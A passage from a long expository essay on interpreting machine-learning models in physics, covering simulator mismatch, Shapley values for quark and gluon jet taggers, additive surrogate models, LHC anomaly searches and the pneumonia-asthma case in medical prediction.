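Jet studies similarly show that giving a network less information doesn't always make it more resilient. The number of particles in a jet is theoretically suspect because very low-energy particles can change it, yet Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou found that it offered one of the best combinations of accuracy and resilience for telling quark jets from gluon jets. In *Is infrared-collinear safe information all you need for jet classification?*, the gap between Pythia and Herwig narrowed as the network received a more detailed description of each jet.

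Choosing features by comparing simulators has worked better in at least one case. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) discarded summary numbers for which two test simulators were incompatible with the training simulations, then transformed the rest to reduce the remaining differences. The estimates of σ8 became consistent across the test simulators, including a third not used for the selection. Both steps were necessary, since some bias would have remained for the third simulator without the transformation.

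### Making two simulators agree

A more direct method is to train the network to ignore the difference between two simulators. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested this on a tagger for jets from W bosons, heavy particles that carry the weak force. A second network predicted from the tagger's output which simulator, Pythia or Herwig, had produced each jet, and the training penalised the tagger when the prediction was correct.

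Physicists often estimate their uncertainty from the difference between two simulators. For an ordinary tagger that accepted 10% of W jets, the background rejection (the number of background jets for each one wrongly accepted) differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. The special training reduced this difference to about 20% but made the tagger somewhat less accurate. Ghosh and Nachman then tested both taggers on a third program, Sherpa. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly as large for the new tagger as for the old one. A physicist who had only Pythia and Herwig would therefore have reported a much smaller uncertainty without having reduced the real one.

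Their second example involved an approximate calculation, whose uncertainty physicists estimate by varying an arbitrary scale in it. Training a classifier to ignore this variation shrank the apparent uncertainty by a factor of two or more, but the difference from a more precise calculation stayed about the same or grew. Ghosh and Nachman advise against training classifiers to ignore theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of nuisance parameters behind them. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) works towards such a set for approximate calculations by giving each independent source of theory uncertainty its own parameter, but choosing between Pythia's and Herwig's models is a different problem.

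The warning also applies to resilience. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou defined it as a small difference between Pythia and Herwig, and also tested the quark share on Herwig. A tagger that does well on both simulators could still fail on Sherpa or on real collisions, just as the cosmology network that worked on SIMBA failed on ASTRID. Testing on a simulator that wasn't used for training or selection gives better evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the tagger will work on real collisions.

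### What a classical fit would reveal

Conventional fits can also use a wrong model, but the fault is often easier to see. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, the residuals (the observed values minus the fitted ones) are +0.17 at both ends and −0.08 in the middle. This pattern shows that something is wrong, and because the model is a straight line, the reader can guess that it needs a curve.

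Like the other tests, however, residuals can't reveal an error that the fit absorbs. If a measuring instrument added 0.1 to every y, the fitted line would move up by 0.1 and the residuals would not change. The shift would be easy to read from the line's equation, but nobody could tell from it whether nature or the instrument had caused it.

When the likelihood is known, a conventional Bayesian calculation gives the posterior of the assumed model even for unusual data. According to *BayesFlow 2*, a neural network's answer can deviate from that posterior and partly reflect the network's training distribution and inductive biases. The physicist then has to separate errors in the simulator from errors in the network's response to unfamiliar data.

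Researchers can still check the simulator with traditional methods. Delaunoy describes scientific modelling as a loop in which researchers build a model, infer its unknown quantities, compare its predictions with data and revise it. Physicists can do this with a simulator by running it at the estimated parameter values and plotting how its output differs from the real data. Its parameters have physical meanings, so a mismatch can suggest what to change. Deciding what to plot is hard, because an event with 100 measured quantities has 4,950 pairs of them, and the simulator could get the correlation wrong in any pair.

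### Whether interpretation has caught a simulator error

Apparently, no one has published a case where interpreting a network's features revealed a simulator error that these other tests had missed. Physicists have cited this possibility as a reason for wanting interpretability. Held asked whether networks that take in detailed, low-level data might be "learning a bug in the simulator code", and Thaler discussed the organisers' worry about soft particles, but neither gave an example of interpretability catching such an error. In astronomy, *The DAWES review 10* (2022) says that maps of the regions a network relies on can reveal biases such as attention to background noise, but are far from giving a physical interpretation.

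One reason may be that a list of features doesn't show whether the simulator describes them correctly. To check that, a physicist has to run an ordinary test, comparing the features with real data or another simulator. Interpretation could still help people choose which of the 4,950 pairs to examine first. They could instead search all the pairs at once by training a classifier to tell simulated control events from real ones. If it succeeded, they could use its output to reweight the simulation without knowing the cause of the difference, but to repair the simulator they would have to find out which features the classifier was using.

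## Do explanation methods report truthfully which features matter?

Methods for finding out which features a network uses can give conflicting results for the same model, often because they measure different things.

### Sharing out the credit

A common method in particle physics is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) measure what a model achieves with only the features in a smaller set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

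φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds to S.

In the earlier regression with two overlapping predictors, v can be the share of variance explained. Each predictor comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are

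½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.111 = 0.236 and ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.001 = 0.126.

The Shapley values add up to 0.361, the share of variance that both predictors explain together. The first predictor looks ten times as important as the second by its coefficient (0.556 against 0.056), but only about twice as important by its Shapley value. Both comparisons are correct. A coefficient shows how far the prediction moves when one predictor rises by a standard deviation and the other stays fixed. A Shapley value shows how much a predictor improves the fit, averaged over whether the other is already in the model. Someone deciding whether to stop measuring the second predictor needs a different number, the drop in explained variance without it, which is 0.1% of the total variance.

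People also use Shapley values to explain single predictions. Here v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and the analyst must choose how to fill in the rest. For a case with feature values 1 and 2, the regression predicts 0.67, which can be divided between the features in two ways.

| Source of the missing value | Credit to first predictor | Credit to second predictor |
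|---|---|---|
| All cases, ignoring the correlation | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Only cases that match the known value | 0.13 | 0.53 |

In the first row, each predictor's credit is its coefficient times its value. In the second row, a case with a value of 2 on the second predictor typically has 1.6 on the first. This case has only 1, so learning the first value lowers the expected prediction from 1.0 to 0.67.

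The first row describes what the model does with its inputs, while the second row describes what each input reveals about the output in this population. Matching cases can give credit to a feature the model never uses. If the model returned only the first predictor, the second predictor would still get credit equal to 0.4 times its own value, because the two are correlated. The two versions could therefore give opposite answers in a dispute like the one over COMPAS and race.

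### The particle count in quark and gluon jets

With many features, few cases match the known values, so common software ignores the correlations between features. The surprising ranking of the particle count that Gambhir discussed resulted from this shortcut. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025) trained a classifier to separate quark jets from gluon jets using four standard quantities: the number of particles, the jet's width, a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum, and an energy correlation that depends on the momenta of pairs of particles and the distances between them.

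The energy correlation had a higher Shapley ranking than the particle count, even though it gives a lower AUC on its own (0.793 versus 0.839). Vent and colleagues explain that the two quantities are strongly correlated, so the energy correlation received some of the credit for the count. A low width moved the output towards "gluon", even though narrow jets usually come from quarks.

They then replaced the width with a ratio that is nearly uncorrelated with the particle count. The ratio behaved as expected, but the Shapley values for momentum sharing were still misleading. When they added more correlated quantities, the energy correlation's apparent effect reversed direction. The count clearly came first, and the whole ranking agreed with their other analyses, only when they used three nearly uncorrelated quantities.

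This shows that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of inputs. It doesn't quite show that the original ranking was false, because each new set of inputs meant training a new classifier. The odd result for width may have been a fair description of the first classifier, which Vent and colleagues say had correctly learned that a narrow jet with many particles is typical of gluons. Like a suppressor in a regression, width can favour one class on its own and the other once the particle count is known. Vent and colleagues could recognise a suspicious ranking because physicists have studied these jets for decades, but they would have had no such guide for a network that had found something new.

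The Shapley values described small classifiers with named inputs. Vent and colleagues also examined a larger network, ParticleNet-Lite, which reads the individual particles and summarises each jet in 64 internal numbers. They looked for the directions in which these numbers vary most. The strongest direction closely follows the particle count, the second reflects how energy spreads out from the jet's centre, and the third reflects how the particles share the momentum. The fourth didn't match any single quantity they tried. A classifier that used only the strongest direction had an AUC of 0.879, and five directions gave 0.901, compared with 0.902 for the full network. Since the particle count alone gives 0.839, the strongest direction must contain more information than the count. Part of the difference probably comes from the variety of particle types, which also correlates with that direction.

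### Translating a network into known quantities

One can also try to build a simpler classifier that makes the same decisions, instead of ranking features. *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) is an early example. Its network picks out jets from W bosons using images of 32 × 32 pixels. That network had an AUC of 0.9531, while a network with six standard quantities as inputs reached 0.9504.

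To find out what the six quantities lacked, they drew pairs of one W jet and one background jet and kept those that the two networks ranked in opposite orders. They then searched 7,545 candidate quantities for the one that agreed most often with the image network on those pairs. Adding it to the six raised the AUC to 0.9528, which closed the gap to within the statistical error.

However, the new network was not noticeably more similar to the image network. The two ranked 97.1% of all pairs in the same order, the same share as before the addition. The candidate in third place was simply the number of particles, which would have raised the AUC to 0.9525. The search therefore found information that can replace what the image network had learned, but it didn't establish that the image network used this information.

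It was still useful for physics, because the winning quantity is of a type that earlier studies of these jets had overlooked, according to Faucett and colleagues. It combines the energies and angles of four particles at a time and gives extra weight to the energetic ones. Choosing quantities by the image network's output also worked better than choosing them by the right answers. Starting from only the jet's mass and momentum, they used the image network to choose seven more quantities, and the AUC again reached 0.9528. When they used the right answers instead, the AUC never rose above 0.951, because the search kept concentrating on pairs that even an ideal classifier would get wrong.

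Vent and colleagues also looked for a formula using symbolic regression, in which a program builds many formulas, alters and combines them, and keeps those that are both short and accurate. From seven named quantities, it found a formula that used five and had an AUC of 0.874. A small network trained on the same seven had the same AUC, although another of their networks reached 0.884 with these inputs. The formula is therefore a good substitute for a small network but loses part of what ParticleNet-Lite had learned. On Herwig jets the difference almost disappeared, with an AUC of 0.801 for the formula and 0.804 for ParticleNet-Lite.

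Repeating the search gave five formulas that look quite different but have the same AUC. As with Breiman's three regression equations, the terms of any one formula don't reliably show which features the network uses.

Two models with the same AUC can also compute different functions, because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks jets. One of the formulas Vent and colleagues found using the particle count n is 17.7/n. Its AUC is 0.839, the same as a longer formula whose outputs are close to true probabilities. For a jet with ten particles, the longer formula gives a 94% probability that it is a quark jet, while the short one gives 177%. A physicist could sort jets with either formula but would need the longer one for a likelihood ratio.

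### Smearing the likelihood

Larkoski (2025) raises a different objection to Shapley values in *A Step Toward Interpretability*. They can rank only the quantities someone chose to list, so they miss the most informative quantity if the list can't represent it. He proposes that interpretability in particle physics should include identifying the energy scales that a network exploits.

His method requires a distance between jets that ignores particles with no energy and is measured in units of energy. For each jet, a physicist counts the quark jets and gluon jets within a distance ε of it and divides the first count by the second. If 30 quark jets and 10 gluon jets from samples of equal size lie within 10 GeV, the smeared likelihood ratio is 3. A large ε blurs the details of the jets. As ε shrinks, the ratio should separate the two types better, and a sudden improvement at some value would indicate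 that physics at that scale is important.

Larkoski tried this on 20,000 simulated jets of each type, reducing ε from 30 to 10 GeV. The separation improved steadily without any jump, which agrees with the theoretical expectation that quark and gluon jets differ at all scales. He couldn't go much below 10 GeV because too many jets had no neighbour of the other type. Doubling the sample reduces the average distance to the nearest such neighbour by only about 8%, and reducing it to 1 GeV, roughly the scale of single soft particles, would take more than ten billion jets.

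This analysis describes the simulated jets and doesn't involve a network. That is an advantage if Kuusela is right that the loss determines what a network learns, because physicists can then study the target directly. But it doesn't help someone who suspects that a particular network relies on badly simulated soft particles. Larkoski gives a formula for smearing a network's own output but leaves a detailed study to future work. At 10 GeV, the smearing would also hide much of what soft particles do.

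### Fitting an additive model to the output

Kuusela's idea of fitting an additive model to a trained network's output is simple to carry out. A researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the outputs, then chooses one curve for each input variable so that the sum of the curves matches the outputs as closely as possible. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answers for these inputs. For a classifier with output f, it is better to fit log(f/(1 − f)), which isn't confined to values between 0 and 1.

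Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, had already tried this on networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. (Caruana was LeCun's opponent in the 2017 debate.) Their five datasets included data on bicycle rentals, loans and pneumonia patients. They measured fidelity (how closely the curves reproduced the network's output) and accuracy (how well the curves predicted the right answers).

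On the loan data, the typical difference between the curves and the network was 1.71 points. For three other methods, including an adaptation of Shapley values, it was between 3.85 and 5.93. Part of this advantage arises because Tan and colleagues chose the curves to minimise this difference. A difference of 1.71 is large compared with the curves' typical error of 2.34 in predicting the loan scores themselves. Much of what the network did on these data was apparently not additive.

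They also ran a test with a known answer. Before training one network, they grouped measurements such as blood oxygen into the ranges that doctors use, so the network's output could change only at the boundaries between ranges. They then fitted curves using the original, ungrouped measurements. The curves had steps at those boundaries, so in this case the method correctly showed where the network's output changes.

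Interactions are harder to deal with, because an additive fit adds as much of an interaction as possible to the separate curves and leaves out the rest. Suppose a network returns the product x₁x₂ of two standardised, normally distributed inputs. If the inputs are independent, the best additive fit is a flat line that reproduces none of the variation, so the failure is easy to see. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the best fit consists of two U-shaped curves, each about 0.49x², and reproduces 95% of the variance. The plots would suggest that each input raises the output whenever it is far from zero, regardless of the other. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the network returns −4 and the fit returns about 3.7.

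High fidelity on typical data is therefore not enough, and a researcher should also compare the two models on unusual combinations of inputs and plot the remaining differences against pairs of inputs. If the network is part of a measurement, the most direct check is to repeat the measurement with the additive model instead of the network and see how much the result changes.

Correlated inputs cause ambiguity in any additive model, even one that fits perfectly. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several ambiguities of this kind and argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) proposes testing explanation methods on additive models, where each feature's true contribution is known. This is a sensible minimum requirement, since a method that fails on such a model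 can hardly be trusted on a network with interactions.

### Internal numbers without a fixed meaning

Vent and colleagues gave physical meanings to directions among a network's internal numbers. Researchers often call these numbers latent coordinates and hope each will correspond to one property of the data. The data alone can't guarantee this. Suppose two independent standard normal numbers determine every image of a galaxy, with z₁ setting its size and z₂ its brightness. The numbers (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, and a program could generate the same images from them. Each of the new numbers mixes size with brightness, but someone who has only the images can't tell which pair is the natural one.

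Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. For any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the distribution of the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data. Unlimited data can therefore identify a network's population minimiser without determining what the network's internal coordinates mean.

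The theorem applies to learning without labels, and a method can still succeed if its assumptions happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues looked for such cases by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to recognise the good models without labels.

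Labels don't remove the ambiguity in a classifier either. A flexible network can mix its internal numbers in one layer and undo the mixing in the next without changing its output or loss. Vent and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained a network ten times to compress the 64 numbers into three. To match the other nine runs to a reference run, they had to reorder the three coordinates in seven of them and reverse 13 signs. After alignment, two of the three coordinates had stable correlations with known quantities, while the other varied more. The training had penalised correlated coordinates, which probably helped.

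Single units can be even less informative. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds to bees, cat heads, and car bodies.

### Estimating properties of the data

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore work with a network's output instead of its parts, and distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know how the model reacts to impossible inputs, but a scientist should ask only about realistic ones. So in the regression example, the scientist should use the one of the two ways of dividing credit that accounts for the correlation.

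Their approach starts with a question about the data, not about the network. The scientist checks whether the ideal predictor for the chosen loss could answer it, perhaps with some extra information about how the inputs are distributed. If it could, a network close to the ideal predictor will give approximately the right answer. Laura's average over pupils with the same Portuguese grade works in this way. If m(x) is the ideal output for a pupil with attributes x, then

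mean grade at Portuguese grade p = average of m(x) over pupils with Portuguese grade p.

If the ideal output is 11 for 60% of the pupils with a certain Portuguese grade and 9 for the rest, the answer for that grade is the average, 10.2. In Laura's real network, mathematics grades rise clearly as Portuguese grades go from 8 to 17. Outside that range, there are few pupils and the confidence intervals are wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the averaging.

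The loss fixes the target, so such a description can be true of the data as well as the network. Oh praises the approach for its treatment of uncertainty, which other explanation methods often neglect.

Laura hardly needs a network for this question, since she could average the pupils' actual mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a network when a more reliable calculation is available. They think networks are mainly useful when inputs are easy to collect but correct answers are not. The approach also requires that a scientist can state a question in terms of the inputs, which is possible for grades and the width of a jet but much harder for pixels.

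### From associations to causes

All this concerns associations, so Laura can learn that pupils with better Portuguese grades have better mathematics grades, but not whether tutoring them in Portuguese would improve their mathematics. Gambhir and colleagues similarly write that connecting a model's behaviour to causal mechanisms requires information from outside the model.

The earlier vaccination example shows the effect of that information. Suppose a perfectly trained network predicts the risk of flu from age group and vaccination. Its average prediction is 8.4% for the people who were actually vaccinated and 7.2% for the unvaccinated, which is the same misleading comparison as before. This is Laura's kind of average, and it correctly describes who catches flu.

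One can instead average the predicted risk over the whole population, first with everyone set to vaccinated and then with everyone set to unvaccinated. If half the population is old, the average risk is (10% + 2%)/2 = 6% with vaccination and (20% + 4%)/2 = 12% without it. These averages are called partial dependence, and the difference between them equals the true average effect of vaccination if age is the only thing that influences both vaccination and flu. The difference is wrong if cautious people are more likely to get vaccinated and also avoid crowds. The network's outputs would be the same in both cases, so no explanation method can distinguish them. A randomised trial could, because chance would decide who gets the vaccine.

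The two averages also complicate the advice to ask only about realistic inputs. That advice is right for associations, but to estimate an effect, a researcher has to ask what would happen to people in circumstances where they are seldom observed, such as old people without the vaccine.

Kuusela warns that the standard methods reveal only correlations. That is correct about the world but too strict about the network, because anyone can change one input, hold the others fixed and run the network again, which is a perfectly controlled experiment. Freiesleben and colleagues note that many papers on causality and explanation study only effects of this kind on the network, and that these effects may not exist in the world.

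In simulation-based inference, physicists can also run experiments on the simulator. For example, they can change only how it produces soft particles and see whether the network's estimate changes. Nagamine and colleagues did something similar when they changed the number of galaxies at a fixed cosmology. Such an experiment can show that a network's answer depends on a doubtful part of the simulation, even if nobody can identify the feature responsible. Physicists still need real data to test whether nature produces soft particles in the same way as the simulator.

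## Where understanding matters most

Kuusela's argument is strongest when the population minimiser is the answer someone wants. A surrogate only has to reproduce a slow calculation, and a likelihood ratio for a known signal is used directly in a measurement. In other uses the loss is equally clear, but its minimiser leaves out what people most want to know. Kuusela himself gave the example of searching for new phenomena of an unspecified kind, where physicists would want to know what the network had found among so many variables. Gambhir and colleagues go further and write that any genuine scientific discovery must be both highly interpretable and highly explainable.

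### A network as the alternative hypothesis

Most searches at the Large Hadron Collider look for one particular particle and may miss others that nobody thought to simulate. *Learning New Physics from a Machine* (D'Agnolo and Wulzer, 2018) proposed letting a network supply the missing hypothesis. The method compares the real data with a large reference sample of simulated events that contain only known physics.

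Let n(x) be the number of events that known physics predicts near x. Every alternative hypothesis then has the form n(x) × exp(f(x)), where f is the output of the network. If f is zero everywhere, the alternative is the same as known physics, and where f is 0.69 it predicts twice as many events. Each setting of the weights gives a different alternative, and training looks for the one under which the real data are most probable. It is therefore a maximum-likelihood fit, with the weights as the parameters. The loss is

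L = (sum of exp(f) − 1 over reference events, scaled to the size of the experiment) − (sum of f over real events).

This is essentially the loss that Thaler presented in London, with the ratio written as exp(f). With unlimited data, f would become the logarithm of the ratio of the true number of events to the predicted number. The test statistic t is −2 times the final loss, or twice the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best alternative than under known physics.

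In the simplest case, f is a single constant. If known physics predicts 100 events and the experiment records 130, the best f is log 1.3, or 0.262, and t = 2 × (130 × 0.262 − 30) = 8.2. By chance alone, t would average about 1. A physicist could divide the data into many bins and fit a separate constant in each, but a hundred bins that agree with known physics would add about 100 to t, give or take 14, which could easily hide the 8.2. D'Agnolo and Wulzer prefer a network partly because it can follow a narrow peak with only a few adjustable numbers.

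To find out how large t can get by chance, the physicist simulates many datasets with only known physics and trains the same network from scratch on each. The p-value is the fraction of these datasets in which t is at least as large as in the real data. The network may overfit the real data, but it overfits the simulated datasets in the same way, so the comparison is still fair.

D'Agnolo and Wulzer tried this on about 2,000 events, which became much rarer as x increased from 0 to 1. They added about ten signal events near x = 0.8. Known physics predicts only about two events between 0.76 and 0.84. Their network had 13 adjustable parameters. Without the signal, t averaged about 13. With it, the median t was 36, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007, even though they gave the network no information about where the signal was.

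The loss doesn't fully determine the result. With a finite number of real events, a flexible enough network could lower its loss without limit by producing an infinitely narrow spike at each one. D'Agnolo and Wulzer prevent this by capping the size of the weights, which also limits how narrow a feature the network can represent. In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain that such choices make a test more sensitive to some signals than to others. They cite a proof that no test can detect every possible departure from the expected distribution.

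### What a small p-value leaves open

A p-value of 0.0007 means that a t this large would be rare if the reference sample were right. The physicist can calculate the p-value without knowing any of the network's features, as Kuusela's argument suggests. But it doesn't show which events are responsible, or whether they come from a new particle, a faulty detector or an error in the simulator. D'Agnolo and Wulzer acknowledge that assuming a perfect simulation is unrealistic. *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (2021) extends their method by adding nuisance parameters for the simulator's uncertainties.

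In this test the network is itself the hypothesis, whereas a network used to measure a particle's mass estimates a quantity that already has a meaning. Someone who rejected known physics based on this test would have only f, a function with many inputs, to replace it, and would then have to find out what f describes.

If the network has only one input, physicists can plot its output, f, against that input. For more inputs, Amram and colleagues describe several methods. The simplest is to compare the most anomalous events with ordinary ones, one quantity at a time. Another is to weight the reference events by exp(f) and see how this changes the distribution of a familiar quantity, such as the total mass of two particles. The quantity need not be one of the network's inputs, which helps in finding detector faults. If the anomalous events all came from one corner of the detector or a single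 week of running, a physicist would suspect the equipment, even if the network had received neither the position nor the date.

Physicists also need to understand an excess in order to confirm it. They would normally design a targeted search for whatever the anomaly seems to be, which requires some idea of what the network found. The p-value from running that search on the same data would be meaningless, because the excess prompted the search. Amram and colleagues therefore suggest setting aside 20–50% of the data in advance if no new data are coming. If a targeted search is twice as sensitive as a general one, and sensitivity grows with the square root of the amount of data, then a targeted search on 20% of the data is as sensitive as a general search on the other 80%, because 2 × √0.2 = √0.8.

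### When "anomalous" depends on the variables

Kuusela distinguished these searches from outlier detection, which looks for events that are strange individually. A signal event usually looks like background on its own, so the signal is detectable only in a collection of events. Physicists also use outlier detection, and there a clear loss can fail to settle the question in another way.

In one version, a network learns the probability density of ordinary events, with negative log density as its loss, and the physicist treats events with a low density as anomalous. Suppose a quantity y has the density exp(−y), which is highest at y = 0. If an analyst records z = √y instead, the density becomes 2z × exp(−z²), which is zero at z = 0. The events that had the highest density now have the lowest. The network has learned the correct density both times, but the loss doesn't determine which variable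 the analyst should have used. A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because the factor 2z cancels.

In *Search for Beyond the Standard Model physics with anomaly detection*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) applied this method to collisions that produced at least four electrons or muons. For most of the search, it described each event by 15 physical quantities, chosen partly to help characterise an excess. To see what drove the anomaly score, ATLAS compared the distribution of each quantity in low-scoring and high-scoring events. The largest differences were typically in masses and momenta, such as the total mass of the four particles. ATLAS found no significant excess, but the comparison is still useful because it suggests that the search favours energetic events and could miss new particles that produce unusual events at ordinary energies.

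### A signal region from a smeared ratio

D'Agnolo and Wulzer's test needs a good reference sample, and for some collisions no simulator can supply one. An example is a collision that produces four jets, all from bottom quarks. Two Higgs bosons can produce such events, but the strong force produces far more of them, and simulators describe that background poorly. *Toward Model-Agnostic Detection of New Physics Using Data-Driven Signal Regions* (Yi, Alison and Kuusela, 2024) proposes comparing these events with similar ones in which only three jets come from bottom quarks, on the assumption that the three-bottom events contain no signal.

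A classifier trained on the two samples gives the density ratio γ, which is high where four-bottom events are relatively common. A high ratio doesn't necessarily indicate a signal, because the two kinds of background also differ. Yi and colleagues assume that this background difference changes gradually, whereas a signal occupies a small area. They add random noise to every event and train a second classifier, whose ratio γ̃ keeps the gradual changes but blurs out narrow peaks. They would look for new physics in the signal region, the events for which γ/γ̃ is high.

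Their one-dimensional example shows why they divide. The three-bottom events follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 4. The four-bottom background has mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The signal, which makes up 5% of the four-bottom events, has mean 7 and standard deviation 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 2. The formulas for these distributions give the following values.

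| Position | γ | γ̃ | γ/γ̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 3.32 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 7 (centre of the signal) | 1.63 | 0.74 | 2.20 |

Someone who looked only for a high γ would choose the area around −10, which contains no signal. The method depends on the amount of noise, because too little leaves the signal's peak in γ̃ and too much also removes the gradual changes. On simulated pairs of Higgs bosons, small signal regions chosen this way captured about as much signal as regions designed using the Higgs boson's mass.

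*Model-Agnostic Search for New Physics in the Presence of Imperfect Background* (Yi, Alison and Kuusela, 2026) adds a hypothesis test, which requires an estimate of the background inside the signal region. The simplest estimate assumes that the ratio of four-bottom to three-bottom background events is the same inside the region as outside. Suppose there are 8,000 four-bottom and 10,000 three-bottom events outside, a ratio of 0.8. If the region contains 500 three-bottom events, the estimate is 400 four-bottom background events. But if the physicist chose the region because γ was high, the background ratio there may be 1.2. The region would then contain 600 four-bottom background events and appear to have an excess of 200. Choosing the region by γ/γ̃ reduces this bias, because the background ratios inside and outside are then more similar.

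Yi and colleagues also found that when 1% of the four-bottom events were signal, one training run could pick out the signal while another on the same data missed it. The loss was the same in both runs, so it can't explain why their results differed. They therefore train several networks and give each event its highest score from any of them.

The filter doesn't require anyone to know which features the networks use. However, it adds the noise to the internal numbers that feed the first classifier's last layer, and these have no fixed physical meaning. The region shows which events to examine, but physicists would still have to describe those events in terms of masses, angles and energies.

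### The top quark without labels

Experiments have begun to use anomaly detection on real collisions. In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) looked for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a single wide jet. The heavy particle would cause a narrow peak in the combined mass of the two jets, but ordinary jets are so common that they could hide it. CMS therefore used five machine-learning methods to select unusual jets before looking for a peak.

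Three of the methods learn from real events without labelled examples. In the simplest, the physicist picks a range of masses and trains a classifier to distinguish events inside it from those just outside. If a share s of the events inside are signal and none of those outside are, an ideal classifier learns the density ratio 1 − s + sL, where L is the likelihood ratio of signal to background for an event. This increases with L, so the classifier ranks events in the same order as one trained with correct labels. With s = 1%, an event with L = 100 gets a ratio of 1.99, and an event that could only be background gets 0.99.

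The derivation assumes that the background is the same inside and outside the range. If some type of ordinary event is 12% more common inside, its ratio will be about 1.11, which is higher than the 1.09 for a signal event with L = 10. Worse, the classifier may learn a feature related to the mass itself, select ordinary events from the chosen range and create a false peak. To guard against this, CMS used inputs only weakly related to the mass and tested the whole procedure on simulated events and on real events where a signal was unlikely. In a similar search, ATLAS ran its method on artificial data and found a significant bias at low masses.

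*Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that none of the five methods found an excess above three standard deviations, and that the largest was 2.9. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 540 tries at a single mass, but CMS examined many masses with several methods, so one was more likely to appear somewhere. Interpreting a classifier after such a result could easily mislead, because without a signal the classifier has only random differences to learn.

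The CMS physicists tested whether they could recognise a real discovery by looking for a particle they already knew, the top quark. In *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), they applied the label-free approach to jets, with the training adapted to this case. Top quarks made up less than 1% of the sample but a large part of the events the classifier selected.

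The physicists then shuffled one input at a time among events and measured how much the anomaly score changed. The most important inputs were the jet's mass, a score for whether it contained a bottom quark, and a measure of whether it had three cores. They compared the selected events with the rest and found that the excess had a mass of about 173 GeV, a bottom quark and three cores, which together identify the top quark.

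This is good evidence for Kuusela's exception, because without the inspection the physicists would have known only that some jets were unusual. But the conditions were favourable. The excess was nominally more than ten standard deviations, the inputs were named quantities, and the physicists knew what the answer should be. A new particle might produce far fewer events and differ from the background only in a combination of quantities. Amram and colleagues warn that plots of single quantities could miss such a combination, and finding the right one may take trial and error.

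### A true pattern that could have killed patients

In medicine, a network can minimise its loss on real data and still be dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

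The pattern was real because doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died after intensive treatment, compared with 11% of other patients, and 20% of those with asthma would have died at home. A perfectly trained network would correctly give patients with asthma a risk of 5%, and a hospital that relied on it would send them home. Minimizing the loss trains the network to estimate how often similar patients died under the care they received, but the hospital needs to know how often they would die if sent home.

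A test on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the asthma rule makes predictions there more accurate. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they worried that it had learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with some pairwise terms to data on about 14,000 patients. The model was about as accurate as the best methods they compared it with. Its plots showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for heart disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor could remove or redraw any curve that looked dangerous.

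Someone could also have found the asthma effect in the neural network by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the network again, but they would have had to think of asthma first. The additive model displays every curve whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but it doesn't show which curves are dangerous. People recognised the danger in this one because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

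### What a trial can replace

A randomised trial can answer the hospital's kind of question without anyone interpreting the model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

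These percentages are the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or before the next screening. The share can therefore rise even if screening misses just as many dangerous cancers. For example, if 100 cancers are found at screening and 35 are found later, the share is 74%. If AI finds another 45 that would never have caused harm, the share rises to 81%, although 35 are still found later. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is therefore an important check. It was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI support found more cancers without missing more, and weaker evidence that it prevented harm.

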